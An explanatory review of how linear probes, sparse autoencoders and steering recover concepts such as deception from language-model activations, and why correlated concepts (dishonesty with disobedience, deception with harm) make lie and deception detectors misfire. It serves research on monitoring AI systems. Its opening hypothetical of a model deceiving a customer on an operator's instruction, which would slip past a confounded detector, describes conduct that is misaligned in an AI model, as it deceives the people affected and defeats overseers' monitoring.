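# Correlated concepts and the identifiability of safety-relevant features in model activations

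## What it means to recover a concept from activations

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long, called an *activation*. AI safety researchers try to use activations to detect properties that the model's text may not show, such as whether an answer is a lie or a request is harmful. In this field, a *concept* is any such property of the input or output that varies across examples. Concepts tend to occur together, so a method that learns from examples can find a correlated concept instead of the intended one.

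Suppose a team building a lie detector tells a model to answer truthfully and collects 500 honest answers and 500 dishonest ones. The dishonest answers are exactly the ones that disobey the instruction. The team fits a detector to the activations, tests it on fresh answers of the same kind and gets a perfect score. A disobedience detector would also score perfectly on those answers. The two detectors would give different results only later, when an operator tells the model to deceive a customer and the model complies. That answer is dishonest but obedient, so a disobedience detector would label it honest.

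Disobedience is a *confound* here, which means a concept that correlates with the target in the training data and that a method may track instead. This example is simplified, but in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspect that a similar correlation causes the failures of real lie detectors.

### Concepts as directions

Nearly all the methods start from one assumption about how activations carry concepts. Write y for the activation, z for the list of concept values in that example, and A for a matrix with one column per concept. The linear encoding assumption is

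y = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

Each column a₁, a₂ and so on is a *direction*, a vector in activation space. The activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. If z₁ stands for dishonesty, changing an honest answer to a dishonest one while holding everything else fixed adds a₁ to the activation, whatever the topic.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version is false, because language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, but each finding concerns one model, one layer and one definition of the concept, and the definition can decide the result. In one example from the survey,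 linear probes on a network trained on the board game Othello could tell black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers defined the concept as "my stone" versus "your stone" instead, accuracy reached 99%.

The proofs that training should produce linear structure cover only the last layer, while much practical work uses activations from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues find that a large share of papers take linearity for granted to justify their tools. A guarantee that assumes y = Az therefore applies to a concept only if the model represents that concept linearly, and nobody has settled whether this is true of deception in general.

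A model's text draws on far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, so the directions representing them cannot all be perpendicular. Encoding more concepts than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts are stored in a single number, y = z₁ − z₂. The value is 1 when only the first concept is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when both or neither are present. No decoder can tell whether a 0 means both or neither.

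The scheme works because both concepts are rarely present at once. If each occurs independently in 1% of examples, they collide in about 1 of every 10,000 examples. If their correlation is 0.9 and the layout stays the same, they collide in about 90. A trained network may lay out correlated concepts differently, but with this layout, frequent co-occurrence causes problems even before anyone tries to read the concepts from the activations.

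### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations labeled for a concept. A linear probe gives each activation vector y a score w·y + b, and training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that examples with the concept score high and the others score low. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe ranks negatives above positives more often than not.

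A probe may score highly only because it has memorised which words go with which label. Researchers test for this with control tasks, in which labels are assigned at random. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that even when a probe succeeds without memorising, its success does not imply that the model relies on the concept when it makes its predictions.

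A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs no labels. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of coefficients, most of them zero, called the *code*. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up learned directions, called *atoms*, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few non-zero coefficients. Researchers hope that each atom will be the direction of one concept, which a person can name by looking at the examples where the atom is active.

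*Steering* means changing an activation along some direction while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. Unlike a probe score, steering can give evidence that the model uses that direction.

Steering with the weights of a good probe is, in general, a mistake. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of d numbers, but they are different kinds of object. For example, suppose the activation has two dimensions, with a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1). Then y = (z₁ + z₂, z₂), and subtracting the second entry from the first gives z₁, so w = (1, −1) is a perfect probe for the first concept. But w points 45 degrees away from a₁. Adding w to the activation raises z₁ by 2, as intended, but also lowers z₂ by 1.

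### Why a perfect fit is not enough

The lie detector lacked identifiability. A concept's direction is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions determine it, so that every solution that fits equally well gives the same direction. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) call a method identifiable if, given sufficient data, it provably recovers the true underlying factors, apart from harmless changes such as their order and scale. Identifiability therefore concerns the uncertainty that remains after sampling error is gone.

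Fit alone leaves a great deal of doubt. Take any invertible matrix M, that is, any mixing of the concepts that one can undo. Then

y = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z).

The right-hand side is another dictionary, AM, with coefficients M⁻¹z, and it reconstructs every activation exactly as well as the true dictionary does.

For dishonesty and disobedience, one such M replaces the coefficients z₁ and z₂ with their sum and difference, and the directions with (a₁ + a₂)/2 and (a₁ − a₂)/2. This gives the same activation, so the reconstruction error is zero in both dictionaries. The sum looks like general misbehaviour, and the difference is positive for obedient lies and negative for disobedient truths, so neither is dishonesty. Infinitely many other choices of M also give zero error, so reconstruction alone cannot identify the right one.

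An SAE is also trained for sparsity, which narrows the choice of dictionary. Yao and colleagues note that a penalty on each coefficient separately stays the same only when the atoms are reordered or their signs are flipped. But the true dictionary need not have the lowest penalty. An answer that is both dishonest and disobedient takes two nonzero coefficients in the true dictionary and only one in the sum-and-difference dictionary, so which dictionary is sparser depends on how often the concepts occur together.

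### What licenses the name "deception"

Theorems about recovery come in two main strengths, and papers do not always make it obvious which one they have.

The weaker result is recovery *up to a linear map*. The method finds the right group of concepts, but the matrix M above is still undetermined, so each learned coordinate may mix several of them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this weak identifiability in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They use strong identifiability for recovery *up to permutation and scaling*, where the method finds each concept individually and only the order, sign and size of the coordinates remain undetermined.

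Joshi and colleagues show how steering differs when concepts are recovered up to an invertible linear map rather than up to permutation and scaling. If the learned dictionary is AL for some unknown invertible L, its k-th direction is L₁ₖa₁ + L₂ₖa₂ + …, a sum that can contain every concept in the group. For example, a learned direction might be 0.7a₁ + 0.6a₂, where a₁ is deception and a₂ is disobedience. A researcher who steers against it sees fewer lies and labels it "deception". The model has also become more obedient, but nobody would notice in a test where lying always meant disobeying. With recovery up to permutation and scaling, the same experiment changes only one concept, though the researcher still has to work out which concept it is and which sign means more of it.

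Recovery up to a linear map is still useful. It means that the information about the whole group of concepts is present, and that some linear combination of the learned coordinates returns each concept. But it doesn't identify that combination. According to Joshi and colleagues, finding it requires pairs of examples that differ in a single concept, for each concept in turn. The team in the opening case had no such pairs. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) presents a method that provably recovers concepts, but only up to linear mixtures, and describes unique recovery of individual concepts as a substantial challenge.

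### The model, the data and the training

When a detector confuses dishonesty with disobedience, the fault can lie in three quite different places, and each calls for a different remedy.

**Does the model encode the two concepts separately?** It may not. If a₁ and a₂ are the same direction a, the activation contains only (z₁ + z₂)a, so a dishonest but obedient answer looks the same as an honest but disobedient one. Neither more data nor a better method would separate the two concepts, at least at that layer.

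If two concepts have the same label on every training example, the data can't determine a separate direction for each, even if the model keeps the concepts perfectly distinct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On the ally's trials, the true bit always equals the answer the game prescribes, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on those trials receive identical labels and end up identical.

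Jayabahu notes that equal labels for two concepts do not show that the model has two distinct directions, so whether it does remains an open question. Equal labels also do not imply that the fit is unstable, since standard training may return the same unique probe every time. That consistency does not prove that the probe's score measures the intended concept.

Even when the data determine the true concepts in principle, a training run may not find them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data yield nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. This can be tested without knowing the true concepts. In practice, according to the paper, two trainings of the same SAE on the same data may yield different concepts. If runs disagree, at least one has not recovered the true concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence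 of success, for the reason Jayabahu's probe illustrates.

Standard quality scores are not enough to show that an SAE has recovered a concept. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose atoms barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Shi and colleagues therefore treat "the value is readable", "the direction is identified" and "the model uses it" as separate claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

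### Counting the discordant examples

In the opening case, dishonesty and disobedience always occurred together. Real data usually include some answers with only one of the two, and a two-by-two table shows how many. Suppose that half the answers are dishonest, half are disobedient, and the correlation between the two is r. Each cell gives the share of all answers, followed by the count in a set of 1,000 when r = 0.9.

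| | Obeys | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | (1 + r)/4: 475 | (1 − r)/4: 25 |
| **Dishonest** | (1 − r)/4: 25 | (1 + r)/4: 475 |

The formulas follow from the definition of correlation. A yes-or-no concept with a base rate of one half has variance 1/4, so two such concepts with correlation r have covariance r/4, and the chance that both are present is 1/4 + r/4. The *discordant examples*, in which one concept is present and the other absent, are in the two cells with 25. They make up (1 − r)/2 of the data, which is 5% at r = 0.9 and half at r = 0.

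Researchers can fill those cells deliberately. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, includes a set of trivia conversations that pairs instructions to lie and to tell the truth with both honest and deceptive answers. Each of the four combinations has 1,967 rows, so the instruction does not predict whether the answer is honest. The researchers generated the answers that go against their instructions under a separate prompt, then inserted them into the conversations.

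Correlated concepts are harder to separate when they are rare, because fewer examples contain one without the other. If both concepts have base rate p and their correlation is r, the share of these discordant examples is 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). For concepts present in 1% of examples, a correlation of 0.9 leaves about 2 discordant examples in 1,000. The correlation coefficient alone is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence a dataset contains for separating two concepts.

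At r = 1, which is called *total co-occurrence*, the discordant cells are empty, whereas even a correlation of 0.99 leaves some examples in them. Since z₁ always equals z₂, the two concepts contribute z₁(a₁ + a₂) to the activation, and only the sum of their directions can be recovered. More answers of the same sort would make the estimate of that sum more precise but would give no information about a₁ and a₂ separately. Mueller and colleagues therefore hold that no method, with or without labels, can separate totally correlated concepts without further assumptions.

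They add that a couple of examples in which the concepts do not vary together are enough in theory. When there is no noise, comparing one honest but disobedient answer with an otherwise identical honest and obedient one reveals a₂, and subtracting a₂ from the known sum leaves a₁.

Real activations also vary with topic, wording and everything else in the text, so a few answers where lying and disobedience differ are much weaker evidence than this suggests. At r = 0.9, a detector that responds only to disobedience misclassifies just 50 of 1,000 answers when used as a lie detector, which gives it an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.95. Those 50 answers are the only training data that distinguish it from a real lie detector.

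## Whether the model itself keeps co-occurring concepts apart

Discordant examples help only if the model encodes the two concepts separately. To find out when it does, some researchers derive mathematically how training on text prediction should shape the activations, and others train small networks on correlated data and examine the directions they learn. Neither group has studied deception directly, so applying their results to it is extrapolation.

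### What next-token prediction leaves in the activations

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from a model of how text comes about. Hidden concepts, each with a finite number of values, generate both the context x and the next token t. Writing c for one combination of concept values,

p(x, t) = Σ p(x | c) p(t | c) p(c),

where the sum runs over all combinations. The concepts may depend on one another through any causal graph without loops, so harm can make deception more likely. The main simplification is that the context affects the next token only through the concepts.

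A language model computes the same probabilities in its own way. Each token t has an output vector u, and the model gives t a probability proportional to exp(y·u), where y is the activation at the last layer. If training succeeds completely, the two formulas agree. Taking logarithms and comparing tokens two at a time gives a set of linear equations for y, with the solution

y ≈ B ℓ(x) + constant.

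Here ℓ(x) is the list of log p(c | x) for every combination c, and B is a fixed matrix. If harm and deception are the only concepts, the list has four entries, one each for both, harm alone, deception alone and neither.

The equations have a solution only if the tokens' output vectors differ in as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions, which is a mild condition. The approximation also requires, among other things, that the text almost determines the concepts and that the tokens being compared carry similar evidence about those concepts. Liu and colleagues concede that this last condition is hard to verify. Their theorem covers only the final layer.

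The theorem still holds when concepts are dependent, because every combination of concepts has its own entry in the list, but the list becomes very long. Thirteen yes-or-no concepts already make 8,192 combinations, twice the 4,096 dimensions of an activation in Meta's Llama 2 7B. B then maps the longer list to a shorter vector, and nobody can reverse that mapping without further assumptions. The theorem describes what the activation is made of, but it doesn't guarantee that each entry can be read back.

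Liu and colleagues also argue that once a text makes the concepts nearly certain, changing one concept moves the activation in a direction specific to that concept, whatever the other concepts are. This step seems doubtful for correlated concepts. The proof shows that the joint probabilities approach the product of the separate ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives little weight to improbable combinations. But the activation depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, which can still differ greatly for those combinations. For example, if a text makes "both present" 97% likely and each of the other three combinations 1% likely, each concept is absent with probability 2%. The product for "neither" is then 0.04%, which is 25 times too small. If the other three combinations are each 0.01% likely instead, the product is 2,500 times too small. For each concept to have a separate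 direction, the remaining uncertainty about the two concepts must also be independent.

Experiments suggest that models keep easier concepts apart. Liu and colleagues tested 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepted" or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, they computed a direction from the differences between paired activations and trained a linear classifier. In the Llama 2 and Pythia models, each classifier responded strongly to its own concept's direction and much less to the others. SAEs did worse. For all four types they trained, the best-matching features had an average correlation below 0.8 with the classifiers' estimates. Most of the 27 concepts concern grammar, gender or language, and none is close to deception.

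### A perfect estimate of deception still responds to harm

If activations hold probabilities of concepts given the text, then a correct reading of one concept can change when the probability of another changes. Suppose a model processes transcripts in which half the requests are harmful. Replies to harmful requests are deceptive 80% of the time, and replies to harmless ones 20% of the time. Then a new line appears that is nine times as probable after a harmful request as after a harmless one, and equally probable whether the reply is deceptive or honest. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the two harmful cases, deceptive reply and honest reply, by nine, then rescales all four probabilities to total 100%.

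| Request and reply | Before the line | After the line |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, deceptive | 40% | 72% |
| Harmful, honest | 10% | 18% |
| Harmless, deceptive | 10% | 2% |
| Harmless, honest | 40% | 8% |
| **Deceptive in total** | **50%** | **74%** |

The probability of deception rises from 50% to 74%, although the line gave direct evidence only about harm. This is the correct probability given the text, so even a probe that measured it exactly would give a higher reading whenever harm became more likely. When a deception probe reacts to harmful text, it may therefore have learned a mixture of the two concepts, or it may be reading a sound estimate of deception that depends on the probability of harm.

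Direct evidence shrinks the effect of the line about harm on the probability of deception but leaves the log-odds shift unchanged. Given evidence of 999 to 1 against deception, the probability is 0.28% with the line and 0.10% without it, so the verdict is "honest" either way. But a linear probe trained by logistic regression produces its score on the log-odds scale, where the line adds 1.05 with or without the direct evidence.

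In the table, the ratio of deceptive to honest replies among harmful requests is four to one both before the line (40 to 10) and after it (72 to 18). The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between two entries of ℓ(x), so a linear probe could read it exactly, provided B preserves the difference. The logarithm of the total probability of deception requires adding two probabilities first, which no linear function of ℓ(x) does exactly. Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore allows for a probe that measures deception with harm held fixed. To find it, a researcher would need discordant examples, specifically honest replies to harmful requests.

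### When one neuron carries one concept

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks trained to classify. Next-token prediction is one such task, with one class per token. The paper assumes that each concept has a strength, that these strengths z determine the input, and that the true class probabilities depend on z through a linear score for each class.

If the activation y has at least as many dimensions as there are independent combinations of concepts that matter to the classes, every optimal network has y = Az plus a part that its output layer ignores. The linear encoding assumption therefore follows from training here. But A can be any suitable mixing matrix, because the output layer can undo the mixing without changing the loss, so the concepts can be recovered only up to a linear map. If the activation has too few dimensions, the best network is generally nonlinear,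 and even recovery up to a linear map is no longer guaranteed.

Single-concept neurons come from a more specific process, in which the class comes first. Each class sets an average strength for every concept, and nature then draws the strengths from exponential distributions, which make small values common and exclude negative ones. Zhou and Klindt add three conditions:

- The network has exactly as many neurons as there are concepts.
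- Activations are never negative.
- Among equally accurate networks with the same variance within classes, training selects the one with the smallest average squared activation.

A neuron that responds to two concepts as αz₁ + βz₂ has a squared activation containing the cross term 2αβz₁z₂. If the weights and concept values are all nonnegative, this term can only add to a penalty on squared activation, and giving each concept its own neuron removes it.

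The proof assumes that concept strengths are independent within a class. Concepts can still co-occur across classes, since a class such as "scam email" could raise the averages of both harm and deception. But the proof also requires the product of all the averages to be equal in every class, so if two averages rise together, some other average has to fall.

In simulations with five concepts, Zhou and Klindt found an average correlation of 0.994 between each concept and its matched neuron when the assumptions held. The average was 0.968 when they introduced a correlation of 0.5 within classes, but fell to 0.049 when they flipped the sign of concept values at random half the time. Moderate dependence was therefore a much smaller problem than negative values. The requirement of one neuron per concept is a harder problem, because a language model has far more concepts than dimensions.

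For that crowded case they offer a different result, in which the concepts determine the class. The concepts can depend on each other in any way short of always occurring together, but only a few may be active in each example, and the compression must keep different sparse combinations distinct. The concept strengths can then be computed from Az once A is known, but an SAE has to learn A as well. When Zhou and Klindt ran a sparse dictionary method that also learned A, the recovered concepts had a correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones if one concept was active at a time, and less if two or three were.

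### Co-occurrence can pull directions together

When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks tended to give correlated concepts perpendicular directions when there was room and neighbouring directions otherwise. Sometimes the networks merged two correlated concepts into one direction, so the model itself no longer kept them apart.

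Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain why neighbouring directions can be efficient. They trained networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, and then to rebuild the lists. Such a network rebuilds the first word's value from

|a₁|²z₁ + (a₁·a₂)z₂ + … + offset,

and sets negative results to zero. If a₁ and a₂ point in similar directions, the presence of word 2 raises the rebuilt value of word 1. For unrelated words this is an error. For "December" and "Christmas" it is usually a good guess.

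Sharing directions between correlated words also requires smaller weights. If each of 10,000 words has its own direction of length one, the squared weights add up to 10,000. In an arrangement that relies on correlations in 1,000 dimensions, they add up to only about 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement. A tight limit on dimensions also favours it. In a smaller test with 12 correlated quantities, the directions formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions and became perpendicular when it had 12.

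In real passages, the network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well, explaining more than half of the variance, but it explained almost none when given any of these words alone. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". If a language model stored deception this way, the concept would be hardest to read in examples where the concepts that usually occur with it were missing.

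Two concepts can be separable even when the angle between their directions is small. In the same experiments, no two month names had perpendicular directions, but a linear decoder still recovered the months, explaining 98% of the variance. Two directions with a cosine of 0.9 are still distinct, but only 44% of the length of each is perpendicular to the other, and a probe that has to rely on that part is more sensitive to noise.

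A small angle between two concepts' directions may come from the statistics of the training data, so it does not show that the concepts are related in meaning. Agreement between separately trained models does not show this either, since they may have learned from data with the same correlations. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between class directions across ten small networks per setting. The patterns of angles had a correlation of only about 0.17 from one network to the next when inputs were uncorrelated, but 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations ran through all the inputs. The task can also shape the geometry without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues found circles and maps in networks whose inputs were uncorrelated, because the tasks involved computing with angles or coordinates.

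### Perpendicular by which measure?

Cosine similarity also depends on a choice of coordinates that the prediction loss doesn't determine. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that applying any invertible matrix N to the last-layer activations and (N⁻¹)ᵀ to the tokens' output vectors leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, the concept directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. If N subtracts the second coordinate from the first, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. Yao and colleagues accordingly describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Weight decay does distinguish between the two versions of the model because it penalises Euclidean length, and this is one way co-occurrence can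 affect Euclidean angles.

An inner product is the rule that fixes lengths and angles, and Park and colleagues propose choosing it by meaning. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. English versus French and male versus female are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. A *causal inner product* is one that makes all such pairs perpendicular. For two directions v and w in the space of output vectors, their version is

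⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀ C⁻¹ w,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Its derivation assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are unrelated. They may still co-occur in running text. So harm and deception could be strongly correlated in the training data and perpendicular under this rule, because the rule makes separable concepts perpendicular by definition. An angle between sycophancy and agreement, for example, means little until one knows which inner product produced it.

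Perpendicular directions under this rule are weak evidence that a model has learned to separate concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies the same transformation to categories that should not be perpendicular. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to sadness, although the two are opposites. Categories made of random words gave the same result, as did concepts in a model whose output vectors were random and untrained. High dimension accounts for much of this, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero.

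The method has a more basic limitation for safety-relevant concepts. It defines a concept by pairs of single tokens that differ only in that concept, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that no such pairs exist for truthfulness.

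## What a labelled probe learns when two concepts co-occur

For concepts like truthfulness, researchers usually label whole statements or answers and fit a probe. Suppose a model encodes dishonesty and disobedience along perpendicular directions. A probe trained on dishonesty labels will generally still respond to disobedience, and in a small enough case we can calculate how much.

### Two concepts plus noise

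Let z₁ be 1 for a dishonest answer and 0 for an honest one, and let z₂ be 1 for a disobedient answer and 0 for an obedient one. As before, half of all answers are dishonest, half are disobedient, and the correlation is r. The activation is

y = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + noise,

where a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and have length one. The noise stands for everything else in the text. It is independent of both concepts and equally strong in every direction. Write t for its variance in one direction divided by the variance of either concept.

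The simplest way to get a direction from labels is to subtract the average honest activation from the average dishonest one. The noise averages out, and the change in dishonesty contributes a₁. But disobedience changes too. At r = 0.9, 95% of dishonest answers are disobedient, against 5% of honest ones, a difference of 0.9. In general,

difference of means = a₁ + r a₂.

Collecting more answers of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but leaves the second term in place.

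A least-squares probe does better. It picks the weights w that minimise the average squared gap between score and label. The standard solution is w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is the covariance of the activation with the label. Along a₁ and a₂, in units of the concepts' variance, Σ has 1 + t on its diagonal and r elsewhere, and c is (1, r). Inverting the matrix gives, up to a positive factor,

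w = (1 + t − r²)a₁ + rt a₂.

Multiplying these weights by Σ gives [(1 + t)² − r²](1, r), which confirms the algebra. The probe's weight on disobedience is therefore rt/(1 + t − r²) times its weight on dishonesty. We call this ratio the leak.

The leak occurs even when the probe is fitted correctly. When the reading along a₁ is noisy, disobedience is a useful second clue to dishonesty, so the best prediction uses both. The table shows the case t = 1, with normally distributed noise and a threshold halfway between the class averages.

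| Correlation r | Leak | Accuracy on the same mix of answers | Accuracy on discordant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 86% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 90% | 58% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 92% | 51% |

For any r below 1, the leak goes to zero as the noise does. How fast it shrinks depends on r, because the leak is small only when t is much smaller than 1 − r². With t = 0.01, the leak is 0.05 at r = 0.9 but 0.33 at r = 0.99.

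When r = 1 and there is no noise, a probe can fit the labels perfectly by putting all its weight on a₁, all of it on a₂, or dividing it between them in any proportion. With noise, least squares splits the weight evenly, but only because averaging two noisy copies of the same signal reduces the noise.

The formula depends on several simplifications, and relaxing them can make the leak much worse. If the noise has relative variance t₁ along a₁ and t₂ along a₂, the leak becomes rt₁/(1 + t₂ − r²). If the model encodes dishonesty noisily (t₁ = 1) and disobedience cleanly (t₂ = 0), then at r = 0.9 the "dishonesty" probe puts 4.7 times as much weight on disobedience as on dishonesty, even with unlimited data.

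Overlapping directions also make the probe less selective. If a₁ and a₂ have a cosine of 0.5, the probe's response to disobedience, relative to its response to dishonesty, rises from 0.76 to 0.88 at r = 0.9 and t = 1. Co-occurrence can make the directions in the model more similar, so it can harm a probe through the geometry as well as through the labels.

Most researchers use logistic regression instead of least squares. The two methods find the same direction if the activations in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance. That is only roughly true here, so the exact numbers would differ. Real activations also contain thousands of concepts. The two-concept case explains why a leak arises, but measuring its size in a language model requires experiments like those in which Mueller and colleagues set the correlation between concepts.

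### Held-out accuracy rewards the leak

A probe with all its weight on a₁ would score 84% in every row of the table. At r = 0.9, the leaking probe scores 90% on held-out answers from the same mix, so a researcher choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would wrongly pick the leaking probe. On discordant answers, the leaking probe scores 58% and the a₁ probe 84%, but these answers make up only 5% of the test set.

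Image classifiers show the same pattern in practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tuned models by their accuracy on validation data that contained the same correlation as the training data. The selected models relied heavily on the confound. When the confound was simple, such as background brightness or watermark opacity, accuracy was nearly perfect on images where it agreed with the label and close to zero where it did not. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it.

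Researchers can fix the table's problem by reporting accuracy on the discordant cells separately. This requires labels for the confound as well as the target, so it only works for confounds they have already thought of.

### A few exceptions against a large majority

Suppose the team has 1,000 answers at r = 0.9, of which 50 are discordant. Adding another 1,000 from the same source would not change the correlation or the leak. Adding 100 discordant answers, 50 of each kind, would lower the correlation to 0.73 and the leak at t = 1 from 0.76 to 0.49. Adding 900 discordant answers, again split evenly, would remove the leak. Counting each of the original 50 discordant answers 19 times would also bring the correlation to zero, but the fit would then depend heavily on whatever else those 50 answers have in common.

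Discordant examples matter even more for a probe that maximises its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. If there is no noise and every answer is concordant, such a probe weights both concepts equally. Adding one dishonest but obedient answer moves all the weight to a₁, and adding a million more concordant answers would not move it back.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies the most favourable case, where the target and the correlated concept occupy separate coordinates and the target's coordinates alone classify every training example correctly. Using the correlated concept can't raise training accuracy in this case. The paper proves that a maximum-margin probe will still use that concept if it separates the labels among the examples nearest to the boundary of a probe that uses only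 the target's coordinates. A little weight on the correlated concept moves those examples further from the boundary, and the examples it moves closer were far enough away to stay outside the margin. Logistic regression trained for long enough on separable data converges to the same kind of solution under mild conditions.

Penalties on large weights have a similar effect to noise. A ridge penalty, the most common one, adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ, just as extra noise does. With noise-free activations and a penalty as large as the concept variance, the leaks would match the t = 1 column of the table. The penalty may still be worth using, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples would otherwise fit accidents of the sample, but it makes the probe worse at distinguishing correlated concepts.

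Small samples add further error. In the low-noise case with r = 0.9, the sum of the two concepts has 19 times the variance of their difference, so it takes 19 times as many answers to estimate how the weight divides between the concepts as precisely as their total weight.

A probe with enough freedom can also fit the exceptions without learning the target. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) observes that a maximum-margin classifier needs larger weights as its training set grows. The classifier can avoid most of that growth by using the confound for the concordant majority and fitting only the few remaining examples through their individual details. Training leads to this solution because its overall weights are smaller. The image models in the reproducibility study behaved in much this way, often classifying every discordant training image correctly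 and then failing on new ones. High training accuracy on the discordant cells therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned the target, so the discordant examples in the test set have to be new.

### Weights are for reading, directions are for writing

As Yao and colleagues' example showed, even a probe with no leak may have weights that point away from the concept's direction. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and took a large weight as a sign that a brain region was involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The two classes differ by 3 units on average in the first channel and not at all in the second, but the noise in the channels is correlated, so the second channel helps to cancel noise in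 the first. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its score correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

They call the weights a *filter* and the direction along which the signal changes the data a *pattern*. For a single linear probe, the conversion from one to the other is

pattern ∝ Σw.

In the two-channel example, this returns (1, 0), which correctly puts the whole signal in the first channel. Making the weights sparse does not achieve the same thing, because sparse weights can extract a signal that is spread across many channels.

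For a least-squares probe, the pattern is, up to scale, the difference of means, so in the two-concept case Σw is again a₁ + r a₂. Converting the weights to a pattern removes the effect of noise on the weights but keeps the effect of co-occurrence. When the directions are perpendicular, the noise is equal and r is between 0 and 1, the leak in the weights is smaller than r, so the conversion gives a direction further from a₁ than the weights are. Haufe and colleagues accept that neither filters nor patterns can disentangle correlated signals, and add that data analysis can't distinguish a correlation that belongs to the brain from one that poor experimental design introduced.

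Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, state that the difference of means recovers a concept's direction if, in the data used for the estimate, the concept varies independently of the other concepts and of the noise. A balanced set of examples can satisfy this condition even if the two concepts always co-occurred in the model's training data. But it cannot separate them if the model learned only one direction for both.

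Under that condition, the choice between weights and pattern has large practical effects. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers to tell land birds from water birds on data where the background always matched the bird, and penalised any reliance on an estimated background direction. They then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With a linear classifier on fixed activations, this accuracy was more than 95% when they penalised the difference of means and about 61% when they penalised the least-squares weights.

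Weights and patterns also differ widely in language-model probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines 150 probes across 25 tasks. Each probe predicts whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into a prompt without such reasoning. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the pattern and the difference of means had a cosine of 0.99. The pattern also barely changed when the researchers refitted a probe on different questions. But r a₂ would be just as stable as a₁, so this stability doesn't rule out a confound.

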